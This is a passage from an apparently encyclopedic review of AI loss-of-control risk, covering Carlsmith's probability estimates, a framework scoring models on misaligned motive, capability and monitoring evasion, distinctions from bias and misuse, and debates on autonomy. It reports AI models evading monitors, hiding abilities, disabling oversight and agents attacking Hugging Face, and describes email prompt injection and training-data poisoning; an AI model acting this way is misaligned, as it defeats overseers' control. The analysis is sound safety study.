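| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
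| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity. He estimated the overall risk at about 5 per cent in April 2021, then raised it to more than 10 per cent in a note added in May 2022.

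The note gives only the new total, but changing one or two figures in the table can roughly double the result. Someone now certain that such systems will be affordable and attractive to build would get 9.9 per cent without changing the other four figures (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). Raising only the probability that safe systems are much harder to build, from 40 to 80 per cent, would have almost the same effect.

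Carlsmith called his original figures unstable. Using low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. The number is best read as one careful person's opinion, which other people can use mainly to find which premise they disagree with.

### Objections to multiplying

Multiplying probabilities in this way is valid as long as each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true. People may find it hard to imagine that they are. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems are difficult to control. If they are, each of three bad events has an 80 per cent chance, and if they aren't, each has a 20 per cent chance. Taken alone, each event has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying these figures gives 12.5 per cent for all three. The correct answer is 26 per cent, the average of 0.8³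 and 0.2³. The first result is too low because it doesn't account for one bad event being evidence that control is difficult, which makes the others more likely.

The number of premises can also affect the answer. Many people hesitate to call anything more than 90 per cent likely, and ten premises at 90 per cent each multiply to only 35 per cent. A writer could make almost any forecast look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith checked for it by rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admits this check is weak, because he already knew the answer from his six-premise version.

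The conclusion could also be true if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI and would add a percentage point or two.

These objections all suggest that the true risk is higher than the product, but others suggest it is lower. Carlsmith says that detailed visions of the future like this one are generally wrong, and that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. Using fewer premises doesn't reliably fix the estimate either, since it can make it harder to see how many separate things have to go wrong.

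### Doubts about the premises

Thorstad questions the premises themselves. His doubt that misalignment will be severe enough to disempower humanity bears mostly on the steps from an imperfect system to enormous damage, and from there to permanent disempowerment. Suppose a sceptic keeps Carlsmith's other figures but lowers these two to 20 and 5 per cent. The total falls to about 0.2 per cent, or 1 in 500. (These are illustrative figures, not Thorstad's own.)

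One reply, from Bengio's essay, is that a large difference in power can turn a slight misalignment into serious harm. He compares AI systems to corporations, which are told to maximise profit within the law because profit is easier to measure than benefit to society. The more powerful a company is, the better it can find loopholes or lobby for new ones. This is a good analogy for how small errors grow. But governments have broken up monopolies and restricted pollution, so the analogy supports a prediction of catastrophe only if AI systems become too powerful for people to correct in the same way. Thorstad and Carlsmith would still disagree about how likely that is.

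More evidence about existing systems could narrow this disagreement. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as a related set of claims, and lists as one precondition that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. The Safety Report suggests this has partly happened already, since models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests. However, nobody can observe permanent disempowerment in advance.

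Official assessments have avoided this kind of calculation. The Safety Report says that experts disagree greatly about how likely loss of control is, and the United Nations panel's brief of September 2026 gives neither a probability nor a date.

### Measuring the ingredients

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to measure some of the conditions before any catastrophe occurs. They drew on theories of crime that explain harmful acts by a combination of motive, ability and weak control. Their 29 tasks cover 13 aspects of behaviour, grouped into three factors:

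- misaligned motive, which includes self-preservation, power-seeking and flattering users
- harm-enabling capability, which includes working autonomously and finding security weaknesses
- monitoring evasion, which includes deception, sabotage and hiding abilities during tests

Each factor gets a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers multiply the three:

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

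The formula multiplies a model's scores for motives, capabilities and evasion, which reflects the idea that a model is dangerous only when all three are present. A model that scores 0.5 on each factor gets a total of 0.125. If its evasion score falls to 0.1 and the other two scores stay the same, its total falls to 0.025.

The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. They were good at recognising their situation (0.71 on average) but much less inclined to sabotage monitoring (0.21) or hide their abilities (0.18). Capability alone did not explain the differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini was more prone to evade monitoring and failed more often in simulations. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the motive score by 18 to 33 per cent in three models that could run with or without it.

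To test whether the score predicts failures, Huang and colleagues ran 400 simulated cases based on 20 scenarios. A case counted as a failure only if the model carried out a specified harmful action and a monitor, GPT-4.1, did not catch it. The correlation between the models' scores and their average failure rates was 0.84, so the score accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation between models. Across individual pairs of models and scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

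The researchers also used the framework to reduce failures. They gave Qwen3.5-27B extra training on the motives where it had scored worst, which cut its failure rate from 32 to 25 per cent. Telling the monitor which tricks to expect from this model brought it down to 22 per cent. The model's performance on ordinary tests barely changed.

### What the laboratory score leaves out

The factors behind a score of 0.17 are averages of very different tests, not probabilities, so the score does not mean a 17 per cent chance of losing control. Some of the tests are also questionable. For example, a model that asks the user to clarify an ambiguous request gets a higher score for "curiosity", and so for misaligned motive, even though a pharmacist would probably want the hospital agent to ask which medicines count as essential.

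The high correlation is also limited as evidence. Huang and colleagues built each scenario around one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from their own list, so the score and the simulations partly measure the same things. Thirteen models are a small sample, and five of them come from the same Qwen family.

Several scenarios also pushed the models towards the harmful action. In one, the agent's instructions were to keep a hidden copy of dangerous code before deleting the original. An agent that did so was following orders, which is worrying in itself but poor evidence that it had a goal nobody gave it. The score may be better at predicting how readily a model will go along with a harmful plan than whether it would come up with one itself.

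The score does not measure whether a model would have the opportunity to cause harm or whether people would correct it. The simulations gave every model the access it needed and included no bank or hosting company that could intervene. A model with a high score could be harmless in a sealed system, while one with a lower score could do great damage if it ran a power grid that nobody else knew how to operate.

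Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested simulations, not real losses of control, from which people might never recover. Unplanned incidents could provide a partial check. Researchers could score the seven models in AISI's July test and see whether Mythos 5 scores higher than the five models that took no unsanctioned actions. Seven models would be too few to settle the matter, but nobody designed that test around the score.

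## How the concern differs from bias and misuse

An AI system could meet all five conditions for active loss of control without treating any group unfairly and without a criminal directing it. Most lists of AI risks include bias and misuse alongside loss of control, and a single incident can involve all three. Distinguishing them matters mainly because a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Three questions

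Three questions sort most cases: where the harmful aim comes from, whether a person intended the harm, and which repair would remove it.

Suppose a company trains a model on ten years of hiring decisions by managers who preferred men. Of the 100 men and 100 women who apply, 40 in each group would do the job well, but the model reproduces the managers' preference and shortlists 40 men and 20 women. The women's selection rate is half the men's, and American regulators generally treat a rate below four fifths of the highest group's as a warning sign. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. The model has no aim either, at least in the sense of steering towards an outcome, because it only scores applications and would do nothing to keep the workforce male. The company can correct the data, change what the model predicts or compare shortlists by sex, and the model will not interfere.

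A fraudster who uses an agent to write to pensioners while posing as their bank is a simpler case. The aim and the intention are the fraudster's. The developer can train the agent to refuse, the company that runs it can close the account, and the police can arrest the fraudster.

The hospital agent learned to value full shelves during training. Nobody intended the harm, so there is no culprit to arrest, and cleaner stock records would not help. People have to discover the goal and change it, and a capable agent might try to stop them.

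If a developer found a way to make agents follow their users' intentions much more closely, the hospital agent would improve, because its goal would concern patients instead of shelves. The fraudster would get a better tool. The hiring model would stay the same, or get worse if the managers still prefer men.

### Two cases that cross the lines

Suppose a user orders an agent to choose whatever goals would do a town the most damage, and then to pursue them. The agent decides to attack the water company. This is misuse, because the user set the general aim and meant to cause harm. But no person chose the water company as the target, so the agent set that goal itself.

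The right response depends on whether the agent has already started. Before it starts, refusing the user's request is enough. Afterwards, arresting the user may not stop the agent, and if the user changes their mind but the agent carries on regardless, misuse has become active loss of control. Bengio's first route to a rogue AI, in which someone creates one deliberately, also combines misuse with loss of control.

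A hijacked agent pursues an attacker's aim, though it can look misaligned. For example, a supplier's email might contain hidden text telling the hospital agent to buy from a company that doesn't exist. The managers would see the agent spending their money against their wishes, as a misaligned agent might, but the remedy is better security. Adewumi and colleagues suggest that a system under such outside influence is arguably not autonomous. The managers could test for hijacking by giving a fresh copy of the agent the same records without the email.

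That test fails if the attacker tampered with the model's training. Adewumi and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of altered training examples, sometimes fewer than 50, made a neural network misbehave in targeted ways while its overall performance remained good. An attacker could plant a harmful tendency in the hospital agent this way and have no further involvement. This would be misuse, because a person intended the harm, but the managers would still have to find and remove a tendency the model had learned in training, just as they would if it had arisen by accident.

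| Case | Source of the harmful aim | Did a person intend the harm? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring model | No aim, only a pattern in past decisions | Usually not | Better data, a better target, checks by group |
| Fraudster with an agent | The fraudster | Yes | Refusing, blocking or arresting the user |
| Hospital agent that values full shelves | Training | No | Finding the goal and retraining the agent |
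| Agent ordered to choose destructive goals | The user in general, the agent in detail | Yes | Refusing the user, or stopping the agent as well once it is running |
| Agent hijacked by email | The attacker | Yes | Better security |
| Agent with poisoned training data | The attacker | Yes | Finding the planted behaviour and retraining the agent |

The questions work well on the first three rows, where the answers agree. In the other rows, the first two answers indicate who is to blame, but the last can show that the agent needs work too. If a hospital classified its problem only by who was at fault, someone could be prosecuted while the agent continued to misbehave.

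### How the MIT repository sorts risks

The largest attempt to classify AI risks is a database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) searched for published lists of AI risks, asked experts for more, and copied out each risk as it was originally presented. The March 2025 edition contains 1,612 risks from 65 lists.

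Slattery and colleagues found that the lists mixed up causes and kinds of harm, so they made two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records which entity caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after the system came into use. AI systems caused 41 per cent of the risks, humans caused 39 per cent, and the rest had another cause or an unclear one. The outcome was intentional for 34 per cent of the risks and unintentional for 35 per cent.

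The domain taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The concern about self-set goals has its own subdomain, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

| Category in the March 2025 edition | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals (subdomain) | 7% | 48% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy (subdomain) | 3% | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxicity (whole domain) | 15% | 70% |
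| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (subdomain) | 6% | 63% |
| Malicious actors and misuse (whole domain) | 16% | 71% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (subdomain) | 5% | 40% |

The table covers bias and misuse as whole domains but machine goals as a single subdomain, so it doesn't show that writers pay about twice as much attention to bias and misuse. Among subdomains, machine goals account for slightly more of the listed risks than unfair discrimination does, but appear in fewer documents. The figures also don't measure how likely or serious a risk is. A document that splits one danger into ten entries counts ten times in the first column.

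Version 4 of the MIT AI Risk Repository, announced in December in its *Repository Update* (2025), added nine more frameworks and about 200 risk categories, which brought the total above 1,700. The announcement doesn't include new percentages for the categories, so the March figures may have shifted a little.

### Where the repository's boundaries blur

In the causal taxonomy, "entity" roughly corresponds to the question of where the aim comes from, and "intent" to the question of whether someone meant the harm. Neither taxonomy covers the third question, which repair would work.

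The repository's "intentional" and "unintentional" labels correspond only loosely to misuse and bias. It counts a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the goal need not be a person's. An agent that deceives its testers to protect its goal could therefore get the same "intentional" label as a fraudster. Bias can be labelled intentional or unintentional. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms that uses the same taxonomies, gives the example of someone deliberately programming a system to exhibit bias. An employer who did that would be responsible for both bias and misuse.

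The "entity" label depends partly on how a paper describes the case. A biased hiring model is a human-caused risk if the paper attributes the bias to the company's choice of poor training data, but an AI-caused risk if it describes the model rejecting women.

The definition of "AI pursuing its own goals" is also broader than its title. It includes misaligned behaviour that humans may introduce during design and development, for example through reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. That is sensible, since the hospital agent's goal came from training, but it means that many of the risks in this subdomain trace back to a human decision. The definition also covers systems that act "in conflict with ethical standards", which, taken literally, would include the hiring model even though it has no real goals.

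The repository places each risk in only one subdomain, which can hide overlaps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon. This risk plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, but the coders had to choose one.

### What people report and what they fear

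A program sorted 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database into the same categories. It put 283 under malicious actors and misuse, 219 under discrimination and toxicity, and 261 under safety failures and limitations, the domain that includes AI systems pursuing their own goals. But 253 incidents went into one subdomain of safety failures, lack of capability or robustness. If the counts cover the same incidents, at most eight are left for the rest of that domain, including AI systems pursuing their own goals. That is under 1 per cent of incidents, compared with 7 per cent of listed risks.

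This is some evidence that the fear goes beyond what the facts support. However, a list of risks should include things that haven't happened yet, and the charts in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* stop at 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face. These incidents are also hard to report correctly, because a system's goal is harder to see than the result. Staff who found the hospital's store full of unneeded antibiotics would probably report a malfunction, not an AI system pursuing its own goal.

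The incident labels also need to be treated with caution. The database tags 416 incidents as intentional but gives only 281 a human cause and 8 an "other" cause, so at least 127 must be labelled as both intentional and caused by AI. Since hardly any incidents are classified as AI systems pursuing their own goals, the most likely explanation is that the program often named AI as the cause of something a person did with it. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident overview*, which uses a language model to classify incidents from the same database, finds that about half were intentional and that fraud dominates the misuse cases. It warns that reporting is voluntary and that patterns in the data are only indicative.

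### Accident, misuse and structure

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed a shorter scheme in a 2019 Lawfare article. People usually divide technological risks into misuse, where someone behaves badly, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective to cover how a technology changes people's incentives and the surroundings in which they make decisions.

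The forty-hospital network shows why the addition helps. No one misused the purchasing agents and no agent malfunctioned, yet the discount for instant confirmation led every hospital to stop checking orders. Punishing a manager or retraining an agent would leave the discount in place. Gradual disempowerment is a structural risk in this sense.

The hospital agent with a goal of its own counts as an accident in this scheme, but the word fits badly because people usually think of an accident as a single event, such as a burst pipe, that is over once it has happened. An agent with the wrong goal keeps pursuing it and may work around people who try to fix the agent. Some later schemes therefore put this kind of failure in a separate category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* mentions a grouping into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.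 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, whose framework the MIT repository added in December 2025, divide risks into misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks.

Structural pressures also affect the other categories. A company that fears falling behind its competitors may skip the tests that would have found a bad goal, and for the same reason it may skip the check for bias.

### Whether bias is a kind of misalignment

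Misalignment is harder to distinguish from bias than from misuse. The hiring model's developers wanted good employees but trained it on whom managers had chosen in the past. The hospital agent's developers wanted healthy patients but trained it on stock counts. Both groups made the mistake of training on something they could measure in place of what they wanted.

Adewumi and colleagues treat social bias and misaligned values as related problems. They introduce bias as the older one, but include it among their arguments about misaligned values and against full autonomy. Models learn from internet text, institutional records and users' behaviour, so they absorb the inequalities in these sources. Adewumi and colleagues think a safe way to eliminate this bias completely is unlikely while systems learn from data as they do now. A fully autonomous system could therefore keep repeating injustices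 with nobody to stop it.

Autonomy can make a bias sustain itself. Suppose two clinics each need 50 doses of a drug a week, but for years the poorer one has received only 40. Its records show it uses 40, because it cannot hand out doses it doesn't have. An agent that forecasts demand from these records will keep sending 40, and each new week of data will appear to confirm the forecast. A pharmacist who visited the clinic could break the loop by asking how many patients went without.

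But the pharmacist would have to think to ask, and the bias came from people's decisions in the first place. Human oversight is a better safeguard against an agent that hides its purchases than against one that copies its overseers' prejudices. The bias argument supports checking what autonomous systems do, but it doesn't by itself show that a person in charge would do better.

The two problems still differ in how they respond to correction. If the managers started sending the poorer clinic 50 doses by hand, the biased agent would learn from the new records and forecast 50. An agent whose goal was to keep the central store full would look for a way to take the extra doses back.

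### One field or two

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the research community draws the boundary of its field too narrowly. They defend the Safety Conception, on which any project that tries to make AI do less harm counts as AI safety research. Many safety researchers would accept this definition, but according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, they often speak as if the field were only about catastrophes that future systems might cause, and treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal.

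Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the label because the boundaries of a field influence which papers its members read, whom they work with, who gets funding and which experts a government invites. They want researchers on social harms and on catastrophic harms to work more closely together, and both groups to take part in political discussions of AI safety. They would judge each project by how much harm it could prevent.

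The two groups already share some tools. Someone who suspects a model of deception, or of discrimination that its outputs may not reveal, can't rely on the outputs alone and has to examine how the model produces them. A method for reading a model's internal activity could help in both cases. The groups also face common obstacles. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 papers and listed control and discrimination as separate risks among 13. The sources of risk it identified include gaps in knowledge, difficulty in recognising harm and unclear responsibility, which could contribute to either.

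This is a good case for a broad field, and it leaves the three questions intact. Doctors who treat infections and doctors who treat fractures belong to one profession and compete for one budget, but they use different treatments. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal concerns who should belong to the field, and its members would still need to work out whether the hospital's problem lies in its data, a criminal or an agent with the wrong goal.

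### Catastrophe built from ordinary harms

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh rejects the idea that the problems differ by scale, with bias and fraud hurting individuals and self-set goals threatening humanity. She distinguishes decisive existential risks, in which a very capable AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues cite her "perfect storm" scenario, in which several such risks converge.

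Several harms could together make a disaster much more likely, even if none is a catastrophe alone and no AI system has a goal of its own. Suppose a region can cope with a medicine shortage if its hospitals find another supplier, reliable news reaches patients in time, or a court forces a wholesaler to release its stock. If each has a 90 per cent chance and the chances are independent, all three fail in one of every 1,000 shortages (0.1³). Now suppose fraud has drained the hospitals' funds, fake reports have made people distrust the news, and forged evidence has slowed the courts. If each chance drops to 60 per cent, all three fail in 6.4 per cent of shortages (0.4³), which is 64 times as often.

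*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a similar case for contemporary systems, suggesting ways they could add to already identified existential risks from other sources. It is a position paper and does not try to assess whether AI's net effect on these risks would be harmful. The accumulative account in general has the same weakness. Societies also repair themselves between shocks, and whether they do so faster than the harms build up is an empirical question the argument doesn't settle.

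Many specialists do seem to think ordinary harms could become very large. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate the repository's 24 types of risk over the next five years. Over three anonymous rounds, the experts gave ratings with reasons, saw how others had responded and could revise their earlier answers. If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts expected the most severe harm from these:

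| Risk | Average probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

"AI pursuing its own goals" was not in the top five, although dangerous capabilities could cause harm through a misaligned system as well as through a criminal. A catastrophe here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage. That is far short of human extinction, and a bad cyberattack might reach the damage threshold. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated forecasts, and that a small change in the definitions could move a risk above or below 10 per cent. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that only rogue machines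 could cause large-scale harm.

### The charge of distraction

Some critics think the separation is itself harmful, because it draws attention to imaginary machines and away from people AI is hurting now. In March 2023, more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and left out the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They argued that companies' actions cause these harms and that those who build the systems are responsible.

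A *Nature* editorial later that year made the same complaint, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* replies that the larger a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This is a sound principle of risk management, but it only partly answers the critics. They could accept that the risk deserves some attention and still object to how much it gets, and to whose concerns get less as a result.

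Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the factual claim behind that objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then reported their concerns about AI.

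Reading the catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants were much more worried about the present harms throughout. This is evidence against the claim that fear of catastrophe crowds out other worries. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, points out that Hoes announced the result with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom". She is therefore unlikely to have been looking for a way to defend concern about catastrophe.

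The experiments are good evidence against one version of the charge, that hearing about existential risk makes an ordinary reader care less about bias. They are much weaker evidence about institutions. A survey respondent can report more concern about everything, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, and time it spends on rogue AI is unavailable for hiring software. Participants also read only a few headlines, which is unlike being exposed to years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the finding does not establish what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

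*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) does consider institutions. It breaks the distraction argument into premises, including the claim that talk of existential risk leads politicians to legislate for the future, and finds them largely unsupported. Attention to immediate harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside the talk of catastrophe. This is some evidence against the distraction argument, but attention to immediate harms might have grown even more without the talk of catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act is a clearer counterexample to the claim about legislation, because its explanation of systemic risk lists harmful bias and discrimination alongside problems of control and models that copy themselves.

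Campaigners who worry about extinction may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that jobs, relationships and mental health raise public concern about AI more effectively than extinction does. If they are right, extinction warnings are poor at attracting the attention that critics say they divert from present harms.

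### Whether it shields companies

The other half of the charge is about blame, and is similar to the objection to saying that agents "went rogue". The 2026 review of anthropomorphism warns that organisations may overstate their systems' independence and obscure the human decisions behind them. A company could also benefit if rules for hypothetical future machines replaced rules for the products it sells today.

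This warning about language is fair, but people can take machine goals seriously without excusing the developer. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study considered misaligned systems along with the other risks, and they assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. A self-set goal can strengthen the case against the company that trained the system, because no user or outside criminal shares the blame.

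The two sides of this dispute partly overlap. Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2023 reply, later led the paper arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Her argument is based on harms to people's privacy, security and safety, and does not depend on machines having desires.

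## Whether fully autonomous systems should be built

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people rises as they give an AI system more control, and that a fully autonomous agent has all of it. They argue that semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit, and conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous ones. Each step of this argument needs testing.

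### Whether risk rises with autonomy

The evidence for the first step is the catalogue of 14 values. Mitchell and colleagues mark the risks as growing with autonomy for nine of them. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), more autonomy brings gains as well as losses. At least one of the nine is doubtful, because they mark the risks of humanlike behaviour as growing but explain that agents at every level of autonomy carry them.

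The catalogue doesn't measure these effects, and a decision depends on their size. Suppose the hospital could save £200,000 a year by dropping the pharmacist's approval, but this would increase the yearly chance of a £10 million error. On average, the change saves money if the added chance is below 2 per cent and loses money if it is higher, so knowing only that the risk goes up isn't enough to decide. The argument against full autonomy is stronger when lives are at stake, because savings elsewhere can't make up for a death, and Mitchell and colleagues are most concerned about safety.

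They also draw on nuclear false alarms. In 1980, American computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the mistake. This is a good reason to have people check before anything irreversible happens. It is weaker evidence for where to draw the line on a scale of autonomy, since the warning computers were not writing their own code. A simple program that could launch missiles would have been far more dangerous than a sophisticated agent that couldn't.

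The claim about semi-autonomous systems depends on whether the remaining human control works. A pharmacist with 24 seconds for each order has only nominal control. Mitchell and colleagues recognise part of this problem and call for reliable override systems and new ways to verify that agents stay within their limits.

Some supporters of full autonomy hope it would help people understand human intelligence or offset human error. Others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply briefly that people should keep some control over such a system too. This restates their conclusion without showing that a system under some human control would still provide the benefits.

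### How today's coding agents count

Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of autonomy levels mentions only creating and running new code. Ordinary coding agents already fit the table's description, so a ban based on it would cover tools that many programmers use every day. Whether an agent fits the full definition depends on its surroundings. A coding agent confined to a sealed test environment would be semi-autonomous, but the same model might be fully autonomous if it had an administrator's password and an open internet connection.

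The longer definition is more sensible, but it makes an agent's level of autonomy depend on how well its constraints hold. OpenAI meant to keep the agents that attacked Hugging Face off the internet, so before July 2026 it could reasonably have called them semi-autonomous. A developer could therefore try in good faith to obey the ban and still build a system it forbids. Applying the definition requires testing whether an agent can get past its constraints, not just checking that they exist.

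### Twelve arguments for human oversight

Adewumi and colleagues instead oppose a system that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. If the hospital agent could write any code, but only to carry out the managers' goal and under close supervision, Mitchell and colleagues would object to it, whereas Adewumi and colleagues might not. Adewumi and colleagues would object to an unsupervised agent that invents its own objectives but can use only a fixed set of tools, whereas Mitchell and colleagues might not.

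Their twelve arguments fall into four groups.

| Concern | Arguments | Does it require a system that develops its own objectives? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals | Threat to humanity's existence, evading control, selfish dealings with other agents, reward hacking | Often not, since an agent can do harm for an assigned goal |
| Faults learned from people | Inherited traits such as deception, social bias | No |
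| Behaviour that is hard to check or judge | Reasoning that a model doesn't disclose, ethical dilemmas | No, but choosing goals could make both worse |
| Wider effects | Security weaknesses, job losses, blind trust, a growing number of risks | No |

Most of these arguments support overseeing AI in general, not just systems that set their own goals. This is true even of the argument about humanity's existence, since Adewumi and colleagues say that autonomous weapons at Zeigler's second level, which adapt but do not choose their objectives, would be enough of a threat if nobody responsible oversaw them.

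Two of the arguments are weaker than they look. One relies on a count by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, in which reported AI incidents stayed below 100 for about seven years and then climbed above 600 after February 2023. ChatGPT had launched shortly before, so both use and media attention were growing quickly. If use grew tenfold while incidents grew sixfold, the risk per use would have fallen. The other argument, that people trust AI systems blindly, partly undermines the proposed remedy of human oversight, because people who accept a system's decisions uncritically will also oversee it poorly.

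The paper answers six arguments on the other side, with mixed success.

| Argument for full autonomy | Adewumi and colleagues' reply | Does the reply succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing people would speed up progress | People would lose their purpose and their own autonomy | Partly: it names a cost but doesn't weigh it against the benefit |
| Developers can make AI friendly to people | They already try, but training for helpfulness can conflict with training for harmlessness | Yes for current methods, less clearly for future ones |
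| Laws and safety procedures reduce the risk | They do not guarantee safety | Yes, though human oversight doesn't either |
| Agents can cooperate with people | An agent that can change its goal may stop cooperating | Yes |
| A truly autonomous agent would be ethical | People are autonomous and still behave badly | No |
| AI cannot become fully autonomous, because it would not rationally change its final goal | Recent experiments suggest that it can | No |

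The reply about ethics fails because examples of people behaving badly don't show that agents who are autonomous in Kant's sense can be unethical. For Kant, to act autonomously is to act on moral principles instead of desires, so someone who cheats is not acting autonomously. A better reply is that developers would need some way to tell whether a system was autonomous in this sense before they trusted it.

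In their reply about changing goals, Adewumi and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to disable oversight after researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. But those models were persisting with an assigned goal, which is nearly the opposite of changing it. A sufficient reply would be that an agent with a fixed but badly chosen goal can also be dangerous.

The paper's overall position is hard to reject because its definition of full autonomy includes the absence of responsible oversight, which few people would defend. Much of the practical disagreement is about what responsible oversight means for each use, and Adewumi and colleagues leave that for developers and others to decide.

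### The case for autonomy

Supporters of autonomy can point to work where waiting for human instructions would defeat the purpose, as on Mars, and to open-ended research, where a list of approved goals would exclude the discoveries people hope for. Adewumi and colleagues cite Riesen (2022), who makes a moral case even for fully autonomous weapons, provided they reliably follow the laws of war. They object that he doesn't explain how anyone could validate that reliability, which is a serious gap when a mistake can kill bystanders.

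Feng and colleagues offer a more moderate view, in which developers choose a level of autonomy to suit the task. They think the risks of their highest level, where the user has only an off-switch, may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with two possible exceptions.

One case is work so complicated that human intervention makes the result worse. Suppose 98 per cent of the hospital agent's orders are right, and a hurried pharmacist corrects half of the wrong ones but spoils 5 per cent of the right ones. The share of correct orders falls to about 94 per cent (0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.5). The hospital might still want the pharmacist to check orders if they catch the mistakes that could kill someone.

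The other exception is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. This exception is reasonable in principle, but after the attack on Hugging Face, developers who rely on it should have to show that the environment is closed.

Another argument is that a ban would be hard to enforce. Bengio pointed out that even if researchers knew how to build safe superintelligent systems, it would be unclear how to stop others from building dangerous ones. AutoGPT had already shown that ordinary software could turn a language model into an agent that pursues goals, so a ban might have to cover anyone with a capable model and enough computing power. This is a good reason not to rely on a ban alone, but it doesn't show that careful developers should build such systems too, since their work could make the methods cheaper and easier to copy.

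### A predictor without goals

Bengio proposes getting many of the benefits of advanced AI from a system that doesn't act as an agent, which he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a paper he led in 2025, suggests using it to help scientists, check the actions of other AI agents and support research on safer advanced AI. LawZero, the non-profit he founded, bases the design on the idea that a system can understand the world without preferring particular outcomes, just as a weather model can forecast rain without having a preference about the weather.

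*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training might keep the two apart. Language models learn to continue text as people would write it, and may learn to imitate human drives in doing so. Scientist AI would learn from labelled records instead. If a drug company writes that its drug works, the record would state only that the company made this claim. The system would treat whether the drug works as a separate question and estimate the probability of each answer from all the evidence.

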